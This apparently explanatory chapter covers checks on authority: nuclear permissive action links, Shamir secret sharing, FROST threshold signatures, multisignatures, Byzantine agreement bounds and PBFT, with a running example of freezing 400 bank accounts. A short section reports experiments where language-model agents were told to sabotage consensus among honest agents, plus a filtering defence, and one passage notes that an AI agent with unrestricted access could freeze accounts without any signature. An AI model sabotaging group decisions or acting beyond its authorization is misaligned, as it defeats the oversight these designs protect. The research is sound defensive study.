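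The safe state is obvious for a nuclear weapon outside a war, but less obvious for the 400 bank accounts. If a freeze requires the court's code and the code doesn't arrive, the accounts stay open. That protects opposition donors but lets a fraudster move the money abroad. The designer of such a lock has to decide beforehand which failure is worse.

### The dispute over eight zeros

Bruce Blair served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later co-founded Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons. He said that before 1977 crews unlocked their missiles with a panel already set to 00000000. They knew the code, and their checklist included checking that the panel still showed it. In his view, the Air Force worried more about obstacles to a timely launch than about an unauthorised launch.

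In response to a question from the House Armed Services Committee, the Air Force said that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. A 1973 manual told crews to keep the code switches at eight zeros "under normal conditions". The launch checklist suggests that the zeros also stayed in place during a launch, which the manual's wording alone doesn't prove. The checklist had the crew turn a single switch and included no step for entering a different code, which matched what Blair remembered from the job. The 1978 manual added a step for inserting an unlock code.

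His best evidence is the official 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. It explains that the command needed to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre and sending it with the launch order instead. Whatever the digits were, the crews had the code beside them until 1977, so the lock could not stop them from launching without authorisation. That protection depended on people and procedures.

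The change came about because Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews. The remaining crews would have to work more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer sleep on duty. That weakened the two-person rule, and removing the code from the launch centre made up for it, because the new lock worked regardless of who was awake. Blair adds that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, in breach of the rule, and that the Air Force had ignored it.

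### Britain's reliance on its officers

British missile submarines carry no PALs. Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, attributes this to the country's policy of "last resort". Only the prime minister can order a launch, but a surprise attack could kill the prime minister and any deputies and destroy the means of sending an order. Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine. A commander may open it only after a long series of checks convinces him that such an attack has happened. Gower, a retired rear admiral who once oversaw the system, concludes that each submarine must sail with everything it needs to launch. A code kept in London could be lost in such an attack.

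Britain thus gives more weight to ensuring that its weapons can always be launched when ordered, and relies on people to prevent unauthorised use. Two authorised operators handle a launch order at every stage after it leaves the prime minister. On the submarine, two officers other than the commander authenticate it. These are rules, and no coded lock would stop a crew that agreed to break them.

The last-resort argument cannot explain the Royal Air Force's bombs, which were kept at airbases without PALs until Britain withdrew them in the 1990s. A BBC *Newsnight* report, which HarpGamer reposted, suggests that trust in officers also mattered. When officials proposed locks, the Royal Navy answered that it would be "invidious to suggest" that its officers might defy clear orders.

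The Soviet Union also preferred to rely on people, though it trusted each of them less. Bellovin reports that it declined an American offer of PAL technology in 1971. It instead used three-party control, in which a military officer, a KGB officer and a political officer watched one another.

### Whoever controls the code

A thief or a mutinous crew may ignore an order not to fire, but a lock still stops them if they don't have the code. The lock also keeps working when discipline slips, as it did in the Minuteman launch centres.

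A permissive action link (PAL), like the two-person rule, provides no check on the merits of a valid order. Sandia credits PALs with improving presidential control, which also means they reinforce the president's sole authority.

A lock also doesn't settle who should have the code. Feaver accordingly ranks technology such as PALs below the procedures that decide who receives the codes, and those procedures below the people who carry them out. He adds that engineers could have removed people from the launch sequence long ago, but that every generation of strategic leaders has thought this foolhardy because people can catch mistakes.

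Suppose the banks' systems cannot freeze an account without a code from the court. Even if the AI agent has full access to those systems and the minister has full authority over the agent, the 400 accounts stay open until the court provides the code. If the minister's office keeps a copy for emergencies, it can freeze the accounts without the court's approval, and the lock protects no better than the Minuteman panel did before 1977.

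The code itself can require more than one person. Some later mechanical PALs allowed two people to each know half of the combination, so that neither could open the lock alone.

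## Secret sharing, threshold signatures and multisignatures

If a six-digit combination is split evenly between two people, each needs at most 1,000 guesses to find the other's three digits, compared with a million for the whole code. If either person forgets their half, they can't open the lock without guessing. Secret sharing avoids both problems. It divides a secret into n shares, so that any k of them are enough to recover the secret and any k − 1 give no information about it.

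Shamir introduced his scheme with a puzzle about padlocks. Eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open but any sixth scientist can. This takes 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, and 252 keys per scientist, whereas Shamir's method needs only one number per scientist.

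### A secret on a straight line

To share a secret under a 2-of-3 rule, a dealer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each of the three approvers a different point on it. Any two approvers can work out the line from their points and see where it crosses the axis, but one approver can't, because countless lines pass through a single point.

The arithmetic is modulo a prime, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Suppose the prime is 17 and the key for freezing accounts is 11. The dealer picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line f(x) = 11 + 5x. The minister receives f(1) = 16. The court receives 4, the remainder of f(2) = 21, and the committee receives 9, the remainder of f(3) = 26. The dealer then destroys the line and the key.

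If the court is unavailable, the minister and the committee can still recover the key. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the line goes from 16 to 9, a change of −7, which is the same as 10 modulo 17. That change covers two steps, so the slope is 5. Subtracting the slope from the value at x = 1 gives the key at x = 0, which is 16 − 5 = 11.

On his own, the minister knows only that the line passes through 16 at x = 1. If the secret is 11, the slope is 5. If the secret is 3, the slope is 13, and if it is 0, the slope is 16. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely however much computing power the minister has. He could still guess correctly one time in 17, so real systems use primes dozens of digits long.

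For higher thresholds, the dealer uses a curve. Three points determine a parabola, so a parabola gives a 3-of-n rule. In general, a k-of-n rule requires a polynomial of degree k − 1.

The dealer can also replace the shares without changing the secret. The line 11 + 8x still hides 11 but gives new shares of 2, 10 and 1. A thief who combined the minister's old share, 16, with the court's new one, 10, would calculate the wrong secret, 5. Shamir recommended changing the shares frequently because a thief must then steal k shares from the same set.

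### Encoding unequal roles

Some approvers can hold more points than others. In Shamir's example, a company's president has three points, each vice-president has two and each executive has one. Signing a cheque takes three points, so three executives can sign together, a vice-president can sign with one executive, or the president can sign alone.

The same method can encode a law that requires "the court and either the minister or the deputy". The court gets two points, the minister and the deputy get one each, and the threshold is three. The court needs one more point from either the minister or the deputy, who have only two points between them and so cannot authorize anything without the court.

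A simpler encoding uses two numbers that add up to the secret. For the key 11, the court might get a randomly chosen 6, and the minister and the deputy would each get a copy of 5. Either of them can recover the key with the court, but neither learns anything about it from the 5 alone. However, because their shares are identical, nobody can tell from the share which of them took part.

Giving each approver points and requiring a minimum total cannot encode every rule. Suppose a law accepts approval from the minister and the court, or from the committee and an ombudsman, but from no other pair. Each accepted pair must reach the threshold, so the four together hold at least twice the threshold. If they are regrouped as the minister with the committee and the court with the ombudsman, at least one of these pairs must also reach the threshold, although the law accepts neither. The designer can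 instead share the key twice, once within each accepted pair. Sharing it separately within every minimal qualified set can encode any such rule, but an approver may end up with many shares to look after.

### Keeping the key in pieces

In Shamir's example of a company, three executives insert their cards into a signing device, which rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. The device holds no secret between uses, but it has the whole key while it is signing. Anyone who has tampered with it to keep a copy can later sign alone, which turns a 3-of-n rule into 1-of-1. The dealer who first chose the key poses a similar danger.

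*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes threshold schemes as a way to avoid this weakness. The approvers jointly perform a calculation that needs the key, without ever assembling the key in one place. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key, which anyone can check with the matching public key. When the approvers' joint calculation produces a digital signature, the result is called a threshold signature.

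The approvers can also create the key without a dealer. Each picks a line and sends every other approver a point on it. Each then adds up the points they hold.

| | Minister (x = 1) | Court (x = 2) | Committee (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister's line, 4 + 2x | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Court's line, 9 + 7x | 16 | 6 | 13 |
| Committee's line, 15 + 13x | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Total modulo 17 | 16 | 4 | 9 |

The totals are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 11 + 5x. But this time nobody has ever chosen or calculated the number 11. Each approver publishes a one-way version of their own starting number (4, 9 or 15), which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Combining the three published values gives the public key that matches 11.

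Joint key generation is easy to get wrong. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, shows how a standard version, designed for groups with an honest majority, fails without one. In a 3-of-3 group, two colluding members can pick a private key, wait for the honest member to publish a value, and then choose their own values so that the joint public key matches the private key they picked. They then know the whole key, and the honest member sees nothing unusual. One of the few published descriptions of the method for elections does not account for this attack. A common remedy is to make each member prove that they know the secret behind their published value. Another is to make all members commit to their values before seeing anyone else's.

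### How FROST produces a signature

The best-documented threshold signature protocol is FROST, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. A Schnorr signature contains the number z = r + c × s, where s is the private key and r is a random number used only once. Anyone can compute c, the challenge, from the message, the public key and a one-way version of r. Because the formula uses only addition and multiplication, several people can each compute part of z.

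In the running example, the minister and the committee could recover the key as a weighted sum of their shares, since 10 × 16 + 8 × 9 = 232, which is 11 modulo 17. The weights 10 and 8 depend only on which approvers take part, so they are not secret. Suppose the challenge is 3. The minister calculates 3 × 10 × 16, which is 4 modulo 17, and the committee calculates 3 × 8 × 9, which is 12 modulo 17. These results add up to 16, which equals 3 × 11 modulo 17, though neither approver has seen the other's share.

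If the approvers sent those results unchanged, anyone could recover the shares by dividing out the 3 and the weight. Each approver therefore adds a secret random number before sending. If the minister adds 6 and the committee adds 9, they send 10 and 4, which total 14, the correct value of z for r = 15.

FROST organises this calculation in two rounds. A coordinator, which could be a program at the central bank, picks at least k signers.

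1. Each signer generates two secret random numbers and sends the coordinator one-way versions of them, called commitments.
2. The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments. Each signer checks them, computes a partial signature, returns it and deletes the random numbers.

The coordinator then adds the partial signatures together and should check the result against the public key before publishing it.

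The toy example used one random number per signer. FROST uses two and multiplies the second by a factor that depends on the message and the list of commitments, which ties each partial signature to one message and one group of signers. This protects against forgery attacks on earlier Schnorr threshold schemes. Deleting the numbers also matters, because if the minister kept reusing the same two, three partial signatures would generally give an attacker enough equations to solve for both numbers and his share.

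The finished signature looks like one from a single signer. Some versions of FROST work with existing software for checking Ed25519 signatures, a common type. The banks' gate would need only one public key, not the number of approvers or the threshold.

An attacker who controls the coordinator and k − 1 signers still cannot forge a signature, but delaying one is much easier. Any chosen signer can spoil an attempt by refusing to answer or by sending a malformed partial signature. The coordinator can identify who sent a malformed one and retry without them. If the coordinator cooperates, one saboteur in a 2-of-3 scheme can only delay a signature, and blocking it takes two, which is the blocking number n − k + 1. Connolly and colleagues also describe running FROST without a coordinator, where all the signers exchange messages directly.

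The FROST document is an informational publication of an internet research group, not a standard. NIST has no threshold signature standard yet either. In its 2026 call, NIST invites researchers to submit threshold schemes as reference material for future recommendations. By 20 November 2026, it had listed 60 preliminary proposals from three rounds, including FROST, but had not confirmed the deadlines for full submissions. NIST's notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been in draft since August 2022.

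A large quantum computer could break FROST, as it could break ordinary Schnorr signatures, so the next generation of schemes may be quite different. At least three of the proposals are threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST has standardized to resist quantum computers.

### Multisignatures

A multisignature enforces the same rule with ordinary signatures. Each approver has a separate key and signs the order independently. The gate stores the approvers' public keys and acts once it has k valid signatures from different approvers. Some cryptocurrency wallets work this way, and thieves have emptied several of them by deceiving the signers.

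With a multisignature, the threshold is a setting in the gate, so anyone who can edit the list of keys or lower k can defeat the rule without capturing any approvers. A threshold signature removes that setting, because fewer than k shares cannot produce a valid signature. The gate must still require a valid signature, though. An AI agent with unrestricted access to the banks' systems could freeze the 400 accounts without one.

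Encrypted data needs no such gate, since it stays unreadable until k holders help decrypt it. Some proposals would enforce warrants this way.

| | Multisignature | Threshold signature such as FROST |
|---|---|---|
| What the gate receives | At least k separate signatures | One signature |
| Accountability | Anyone with the list of keys can see who signed | The signature does not identify the signers |
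| Secrecy | Exposes the signers | Hides the signers |
| Changing the approvers | Update the list at every gate | Issue new shares and keep the public key |
| Cutting off a former approver | Remove the key from the list | Depends on others destroying their old shares, or on a new key |

**Accountability and secrecy.** Boneh and Komlo's *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* divides existing threshold schemes into those that reveal nothing about the signers and those that identify all of them. The difference matters if the 400 accounts turn out to belong to opposition donors. Under a 2-of-3 rule with a FROST signature, the minister, the court and the committee could each claim that the other two had approved the freeze. The coordinator would know who signed, but the public would have to trust its records.

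Hiding who approved the freeze can also be useful, because if the accounts belong to a criminal gang, it makes it harder for the gang to single out a judge for bribery or revenge. Boneh and Komlo propose a hybrid in which the signature hides the signers from the public, but anyone with a secret tracing key can identify them. The hybrid also hides the threshold, according to *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). How useful the hybrid is for holding a government to account depends on who has the tracing key. An independent auditor could use the key to investigate the minister, but a minister who controlled it could decline to use it.

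A multisignature seems the better default for public acts such as a government freeze on someone's accounts. The account holder has a strong claim to know which authorities agreed to the freeze, and the gate has only a few signatures to check.

**Changing the approvers.** Ministers and judges leave office, so any government scheme must cope with turnover. Adding a member to Shamir's scheme is easy, because the holders can calculate another point on the line without changing the existing shares. Removing one is harder because, as Shamir noted, a departing executive's share is gone only when he has made it inaccessible even to himself.

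Issuing new shares to everyone else helps only if enough people destroy their old ones. If a former minister and a former committee chair kept their old shares, 16 and 9, they could still combine them to recover the secret, 11. The only sure remedy is a new key, and every gate then needs the new public key. With a multisignature, deleting the former minister's key from the gate's list stops it from counting, even if he kept copies. But whoever controls that list could add approvers of their own.

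### The cryptographers' lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the field's main scholarly society, had to abandon an election in 2025 because its threshold was too strict. Members voted online from 17 October to 16 November for three directors and four officers, using the open-source voting system Helios. Three trustees each had a private key, and decrypting the result required all three keys. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that two trustees uploaded what the system needed, but the third, the cryptographer Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key, so nobody could read the result.

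The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and cancelled the election. It scheduled a new one to run from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and voters but a 2-of-3 threshold and written procedures for handling keys. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

The association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to read the result or individual votes. Helios publishes enough for others to check the count, so the trustees' main job was to protect ballot secrecy. Heise online's *WTF* observes that the group seems to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out.

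That choice had a logic, since members can vote again after a lost key, with a delay of about five weeks in this case, but nobody can make exposed votes secret again. The association still had simple ways to guard against a lost key. Benaloh and colleagues had already pointed out that losing any one key in a system like Helios prevents the count, and had described a remedy for three trustees sitting around a table. Each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two trustees then hold all three keys between them, so the rule becomes 2-of-3.

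The new threshold weakened the original protection, since any two trustees together could now read the votes. A commenter on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) raised this objection, and another proposed five trustees with a threshold of three. With that arrangement, no two trustees could have read the votes and the election would have survived the loss of two keys, but the association would have had to find two more trustees.

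### What a valid signature proves

A valid threshold signature or multisignature proves that a qualified set of keys or shares signed one particular message. If the message lists 400 names and someone changes one after the approvers have signed, the signature no longer matches. This protection covers only what is in the message. If the approvers sign an order to freeze "the accounts on the attached list" and the message doesn't include the list, someone can substitute a different list and the signature will still match.

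The signature cannot prove who used the keys, because a thief with the committee's share produces the same partial signature as the committee. It also does not prove that the approvers read what they signed. Benaloh and colleagues report that election trustees typically all use identical software and often just press the buttons they are told to press.

Connolly and colleagues recommend that applications check each message so that signers don't become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". In a digital currency, each signer might check that a transaction has the right format and that the relevant parties intended it. The court's software could similarly check that a freezing order cites a legal power, lists 400 account numbers and has not expired. Neither these checks nor the signature can show that the facts behind the order are true or that the freeze is lawful.

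## How many faulty or captured members a quorum can survive

So far, a single gate has counted the approvals, but several banks may hold the 400 accounts, each with its own gate. Suppose the rule is 2-of-3, the court approves the freeze and the minister refuses. A captured committee could send an approval to one bank and a refusal to another, so that half the accounts freeze and the money in the rest disappears. Sending conflicting statements to different parties is called equivocation. The banks could compare what the committee told them, but a corrupt bank could lie about what it was told.

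*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) studied this problem among computers that had to agree on a clock time or a sensor reading. A faulty processor might report one value to some processors and another to the rest, so that each calculated a different average. The paper proved that a system needs four processors to tolerate one faulty one. Until then, people had generally assumed that three were enough, according to Lamport's later note on the paper.

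### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the problem as a story. Lamport admits in a note on the 1982 paper that the main reason for writing it was to give the problem its new name. A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to his lieutenants, and the generals can communicate only by messenger. Any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. A solution must meet two conditions:

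- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

The messages are oral. A lieutenant knows who sent him each message, but he can't prove to anyone else what it said. With a commander, two lieutenants and one traitor, the conditions conflict:

1. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that his order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander told him to.
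2. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order. Lieutenant 1 has received exactly the same messages as before, so he must attack again.
3. Lieutenant 2 has an order to retreat and a report from Lieutenant 1 of an order to attack. For all he knows, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 is lying, so he must retreat.
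4. With a traitor in command, one loyal lieutenant therefore attacks while the other retreats, which breaks the first condition.

More discussion doesn't help, because the traitor can keep his story consistent. Pease and colleagues proved that the result holds even with unlimited rounds of messages. Lamport and colleagues refer readers to that 1980 proof and warn them to be very suspicious of informal arguments like the one above, since plausible "proofs" in this field have turned out to be wrong.

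Because three generals cannot survive one traitor, six cannot survive two. If six could, then three could survive one traitor by each playing the parts of two of the six, since the traitor would control only two parts. In general, surviving m traitors with oral messages takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

With a fourth general, the group can survive one traitor. The commander sends an order to each of three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received. He then follows the majority of the commander's order and the two reports, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions of the order, so he follows it. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they choose the same action.

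The same method works for larger groups, but the number of messages grows quickly. Four generals with one traitor need 9 messages, seven with two need 156, and ten with three need 3,609.

### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

A member with a crash fault works correctly until it permanently stops responding. A member with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including staying silent, lying consistently or telling different members different things. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) also defines omission faults, where a member follows the rules but some of its messages are lost. An unavailable approver has a crash or omission fault, and a captured approver has a Byzantine fault.

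A Byzantine fault can occur without malice. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a failing input device that puts a borderline voltage on a wire, so that some processors read 0 and others read 1. Processors connected to the same wire may therefore still receive different values.

### Why the number is 3f + 1

A quorum is a set of members large enough to decide for the whole group. Suppose the group has n members, at most f of them are faulty, and any k members form a quorum.

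Two conflicting decisions require two quorums. These have 2k places between them and only n members to fill them, so at least 2k − n members belong to both. An honest member won't support both "freeze" and "do not freeze" for the same order. The group therefore cannot reach both decisions if every overlap contains an honest member, which means that the overlap must be larger than f:

2k − n ≥ f + 1

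The honest members must also be able to form a quorum by themselves, because the faulty ones may never answer:

k ≤ n − f

The largest possible k is n − f. Substituting this into the first condition gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f + 1.

If one of four members is faulty, a quorum of three satisfies both conditions. Any two quorums share at least two members, so at least one shared member is honest, and the three honest members can decide without the faulty one. If one of three members is faulty, no quorum size satisfies both conditions.

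| Members (n) | Quorum (k) | Captured members who can split the group (2k − n) | Silent members who can stall it (n − k + 1) | Survives one Byzantine fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | No, one member can split it |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | No, one member can stall it |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | No, one member can split it |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | Yes, and it survives two |

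With one gate, a 2-of-3 rule withstood one captured approver, and the number of members needed to force an act plus the number needed to block it equaled n + 1. Without a common gate, it still takes k captured members to force a decision that no honest member supports. It can take far fewer to split the group into quorums that approve conflicting decisions, because honest members who have been told different things fill the remaining places in each quorum.

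The five-member rows show that the quorum has to grow with the group. *SoK* (2025), a review of consensus protocols, gives a similar overlap proof using quorums of 2f + 1 and states that the overlap is large enough whenever n is at least 3f + 1. This is true when n is exactly 3f + 1 but not when n is larger. In a group of five with one faulty member, two quorums of three may share only that member.

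Surviving crash faults takes fewer members. Because no member sends false information, an overlap of one member is enough, and the same calculation gives n ≥ 2f + 1, so three members can survive one crash.

### What signatures change

If the commander has to sign his orders, he can no longer blame a lieutenant for the contradiction. Suppose he sends Lieutenant 1 a signed order to attack and Lieutenant 2 a signed order to retreat. When the lieutenants exchange these orders, each sees that the commander signed both and is therefore a traitor. Both then follow the same default rule and retreat.

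A traitor might still try to reveal a second signed order to just one lieutenant at the last moment. To prevent this, each lieutenant adds his signature to an order before passing it on. Surviving m traitors takes m + 1 rounds, and an order that first reaches a lieutenant in the last round must carry the signatures of m other lieutenants. If the commander is a traitor, at most m − 1 of the lieutenants are, so at least one of those m signers is loyal and has already sent the order to everyone else.

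With signed messages, the loyal lieutenants agree however many traitors there are. But Lamport's note on the 1980 paper gives a stricter requirement of at least 2f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. This matters when outsiders rely on the result. For example, a bank that took no part in the discussion can trust a report from a majority of the members only if most members are honest.

Both figures hold only if there is a known limit on how long a messenger can take, because a lieutenant has to know when no more messages will arrive.

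### When nobody knows how long to wait

Dwork and colleagues studied networks between the two extremes of reliable deadlines and no deadlines at all. In one version, a limit on delays exists but nobody knows what it is. In the other, the members know the limit, but it applies only after some unknown moment, for example once an outage ends. They call both conditions partial synchrony. Their results, combined with earlier ones, give the smallest group that can survive f faults:

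| Type of fault | Known limit on delays | Partial synchrony | No limit on delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | No minimum | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, with signatures | No minimum | 3f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |

Under partial synchrony, signatures no longer reduce the number of members needed. Suppose three computers, A, B and C, must agree on whether to freeze an account. A's initial vote is yes, C's is no, and an attacker controls B. Messages between A and C are delayed.

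B sends A a signed message in favour of the freeze and C a signed message against it. A can't wait indefinitely for C, which may have crashed. Since everyone A has heard from supports the freeze, A decides to freeze the account. C reasons the same way and decides to leave the account open. The two signed messages prove that B lied, but A and C can compare them only after both have decided.

Dwork and colleagues reject setting a deadline and treating any member that misses it as faulty, because too short a deadline could soon make every member count as faulty. The rule also helps attackers, since slowing an honest computer until the others expel it is generally easier than taking it over, as Castro and Liskov (1999) point out in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*.

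The "impossible" column comes from a result known as FLP, after Fischer, Lynch and Paterson. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) showed that if messages can take any length of time, no fixed procedure can guarantee a decision when even one member might stop. This is true even if no member lies and every message eventually arrives, because the members cannot distinguish a stopped member from a slow one. The proof shows that some starting positions leave both outcomes open, and that an unlucky sequence of delays can keep both open forever.

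Groups can still reach decisions in practice, although FLP rules out a guarantee that they will. Fischer and colleagues mention two ways forward, more realistic timing assumptions and procedures that finish with probability 1. Dwork and colleagues took the first. Their protocols never produce conflicting decisions, however late messages arrive, but guarantee a decision only once the network stabilizes. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a retrospective on Nancy Lynch's work, describes this approach, called partial synchrony, as the leading way around FLP. With such a protocol, a network outage cannot leave honest computers with conflicting decisions about the 400 accounts, but it can still delay a proper freeze long enough for a fraudster to move the money.

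### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

Castro and Liskov turned these ideas into PBFT, a protocol fast enough for ordinary use. It keeps identical copies of a service on 3f + 1 computers and makes them carry out the same requests in the same order. One computer, the primary, proposes the order, and the others are backups.

Suppose computers A, B, C and D keep the register of freezing orders, and A is the primary. An authorised official sends A a signed request to freeze the 400 accounts.

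1. **Pre-prepare.** A gives the request the next number, say 17, and sends its proposal to the backups.
2. **Prepare.** Each backup that accepts the proposal announces this to all the other computers. A computer is "prepared" once it has A's proposal and matching announcements from two backups, which may include its own.
3. **Commit.** Each prepared computer announces that it is ready to commit. A computer carries out request 17 once it has three matching commit messages, again counting its own, and has finished all earlier requests.

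The computers then reply to the official, who accepts a result when two of them report it, because at least one of the two must be honest.

Suppose an attacker controls A, which sends the freeze to B and C as number 17 but sends D a different request with the same number. B and C have each other's announcements, so they become prepared. D has only its own announcement, so it cannot proceed. Two honest computers therefore never prepare different requests under the same number while A is the primary.

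The commit phase protects the decision when the primary changes. If B acted as soon as it was prepared and then lost its connection, the others might choose a new primary and give number 17 to another request. B therefore waits for three commit messages, which ensures that at least two honest computers have prepared the freeze. A new primary must hear from three of the four computers, counting itself, before it takes over, so at least one of those honest computers will report the freeze.

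A captured primary can also ignore the request. The official then sends it to all four computers, and the backups replace the primary if it still does nothing. One captured computer can delay an order but can't block it permanently, as long as the network eventually recovers.

Castro and Liskov tested PBFT on a file system and found it only 3% slower than a standard version with no copies when nothing failed. The protection depends on computers failing independently, so Castro and Liskov recommend giving each one its own software, operating system, password and administrator, all different from the others'. PBFT doesn't keep data secret, because any computer can leak what it stores. Like coded locks and threshold signatures, it also doesn't check whether an authorised request is proper.

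### More than a third

The one-third limit assumes that the designer wants equal protection against split decisions and stalled decisions. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) starts from a more general limit for partial synchrony. A protocol can prevent splits when an attacker controls less than a share α of the members, and prevent stalls when the attacker controls less than a share β, only if α + 2β ≤ 1. When α and β are equal, each can be at most one third.

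The overlap calculation shows how this works in a group of ten.

| Quorum | Captured members it survives without splitting | Silent members it survives without stalling |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 of 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 of 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 of 10 | 9 | 0 |

Adding one member to the quorum protects against two more equivocating members but one fewer silent member. A designer who considers contradictory orders much worse than late ones might therefore accept 8-of-10. If delays have known limits, the condition relaxes to α + β ≤ 1, so α and β can both be one half.

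Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's own results cover what happens after an attacker exceeds the limit. In some protocols, a split leaves signed messages that prove the guilt of at least a third of the members. The honest members can then agree to expel the culprits, undo recent decisions and carry on. If the attacker controls just under five-ninths of the group, expelling three-ninths leaves the attacker with just under two-ninths. That is less than a third of the remaining six-ninths, so the attacker can't cause a second split. An attacker with just under two-thirds of the original group can cause two splits but not three.

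The recovery works only if messages around the time of the attack arrive within a known time limit, which can be much longer than the normal delay. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that without such a limit, the group might have to undo decisions from arbitrarily far back. Even a successful recovery restores only the members' records. If one bank released an account because of a false decision, the money may be gone before the group corrects it.

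### AI agents as members

The 3f + 1 bound means that a suitable procedure exists, but members who don't follow one may fail to agree even when there are far fewer faulty members than the bound allows. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked groups of language-model agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each group had 15 honest agents, and any Byzantine agents were instructed to prevent agreement. In theory, 15 honest members can tolerate up to seven Byzantine ones. At one setting, with ten runs for each number of Byzantine agents, the honest agents all agreed in seven runs with no Byzantine agents, one run with two, and three runs with four. Allowing up to 30 rounds didn't reliably help.

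Anand and Pappas then added a filter based on earlier consensus research. If there are B Byzantine agents, the filter removes the B highest and B lowest proposals before each honest agent sees them. At the same setting, the honest agents agreed in all ten runs with two Byzantine agents and in all ten with four. The filter suited this attack because the Byzantine agents had instructions to push towards the extremes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who proposed values within the honest range could evade it.

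*Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents often failed to agree even when none was Byzantine, and one Byzantine agent was enough to make their success rate collapse. Both experiments used small models (3 to 14 billion parameters), so the failure rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The filter's success still suggests that an AI model may help a member form a view, but ordinary code should exchange and count the votes.

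### Members who fall together

Setting a single limit f on the number of faulty members means treating every group of f members as equally likely to fail together. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, point out that an attacker may more easily capture servers that are close together, share an administrator or run the same software. They therefore list the sets of members that might fail together and assume that all the faulty members belong to one of those sets.

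*General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-Party Computation* recounts that Hirt and Maurer found the matching conditions in 1997 for groups that jointly compute a result from private data. If captured members leak what they know but still follow the procedure, the group can compute any result securely as long as no two listed sets together include everybody. If captured members may do anything, no three listed sets may together include everybody. The three-set condition also determines whether Byzantine agreement is possible without signatures. The 3f + 1 bound is a special case, because if any f members might fail together, three such sets can cover the whole group exactly when the group has 3f or fewer members.

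Suppose there are six computers: A and B are in one data centre, C and D are in another, and E and F each have a site of their own. An attacker can capture any one site, so the list is {A, B}, {C, D}, {E} and {F}. Six computers are enough, because no three of these sets together include all six. A simple count would set f at 2 and require seven.

A quorum can then be everyone outside one listed set. Leaving out {A, B} gives C, D, E and F, and leaving out {C, D} gives A, B, E and F. These quorums share E and F, which are not in the same listed set, so at least one of them is honest.

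Now suppose E and F have the same administrator, whom an attacker could bribe. The list becomes {A, B}, {C, D} and {E, F}, which together include all six computers. No arrangement of votes can then guarantee agreement under partial synchrony, although no computer has moved or changed. Adding a seventh computer would restore the guarantee if it had its own site and administrator, but not if it went into one of the existing sites.

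Malkhi and Reiter set a stricter test for a client that reads unsigned data directly from the servers. The client has to distinguish the latest value from outdated and invented ones, so it accepts only a value that more than f servers report. Any two quorums must then share at least 2f + 1 servers, which requires n ≥ 4f + 1. If the design instead lists which sets of servers may fail together, no four of those sets may cover all the servers. The original six computers don't meet this condition, because their four sites include all of them, so they would have to store signed data.

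Hirt and Tschudi (2013) argue in *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation* that listing the sets of members who could be corrupted together describes real requirements better than a simple threshold does, particularly for small groups. In large groups, the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of members, and their protocols need more communication as the number of sets grows.

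## Applying the bounds to courts, legislatures and executives

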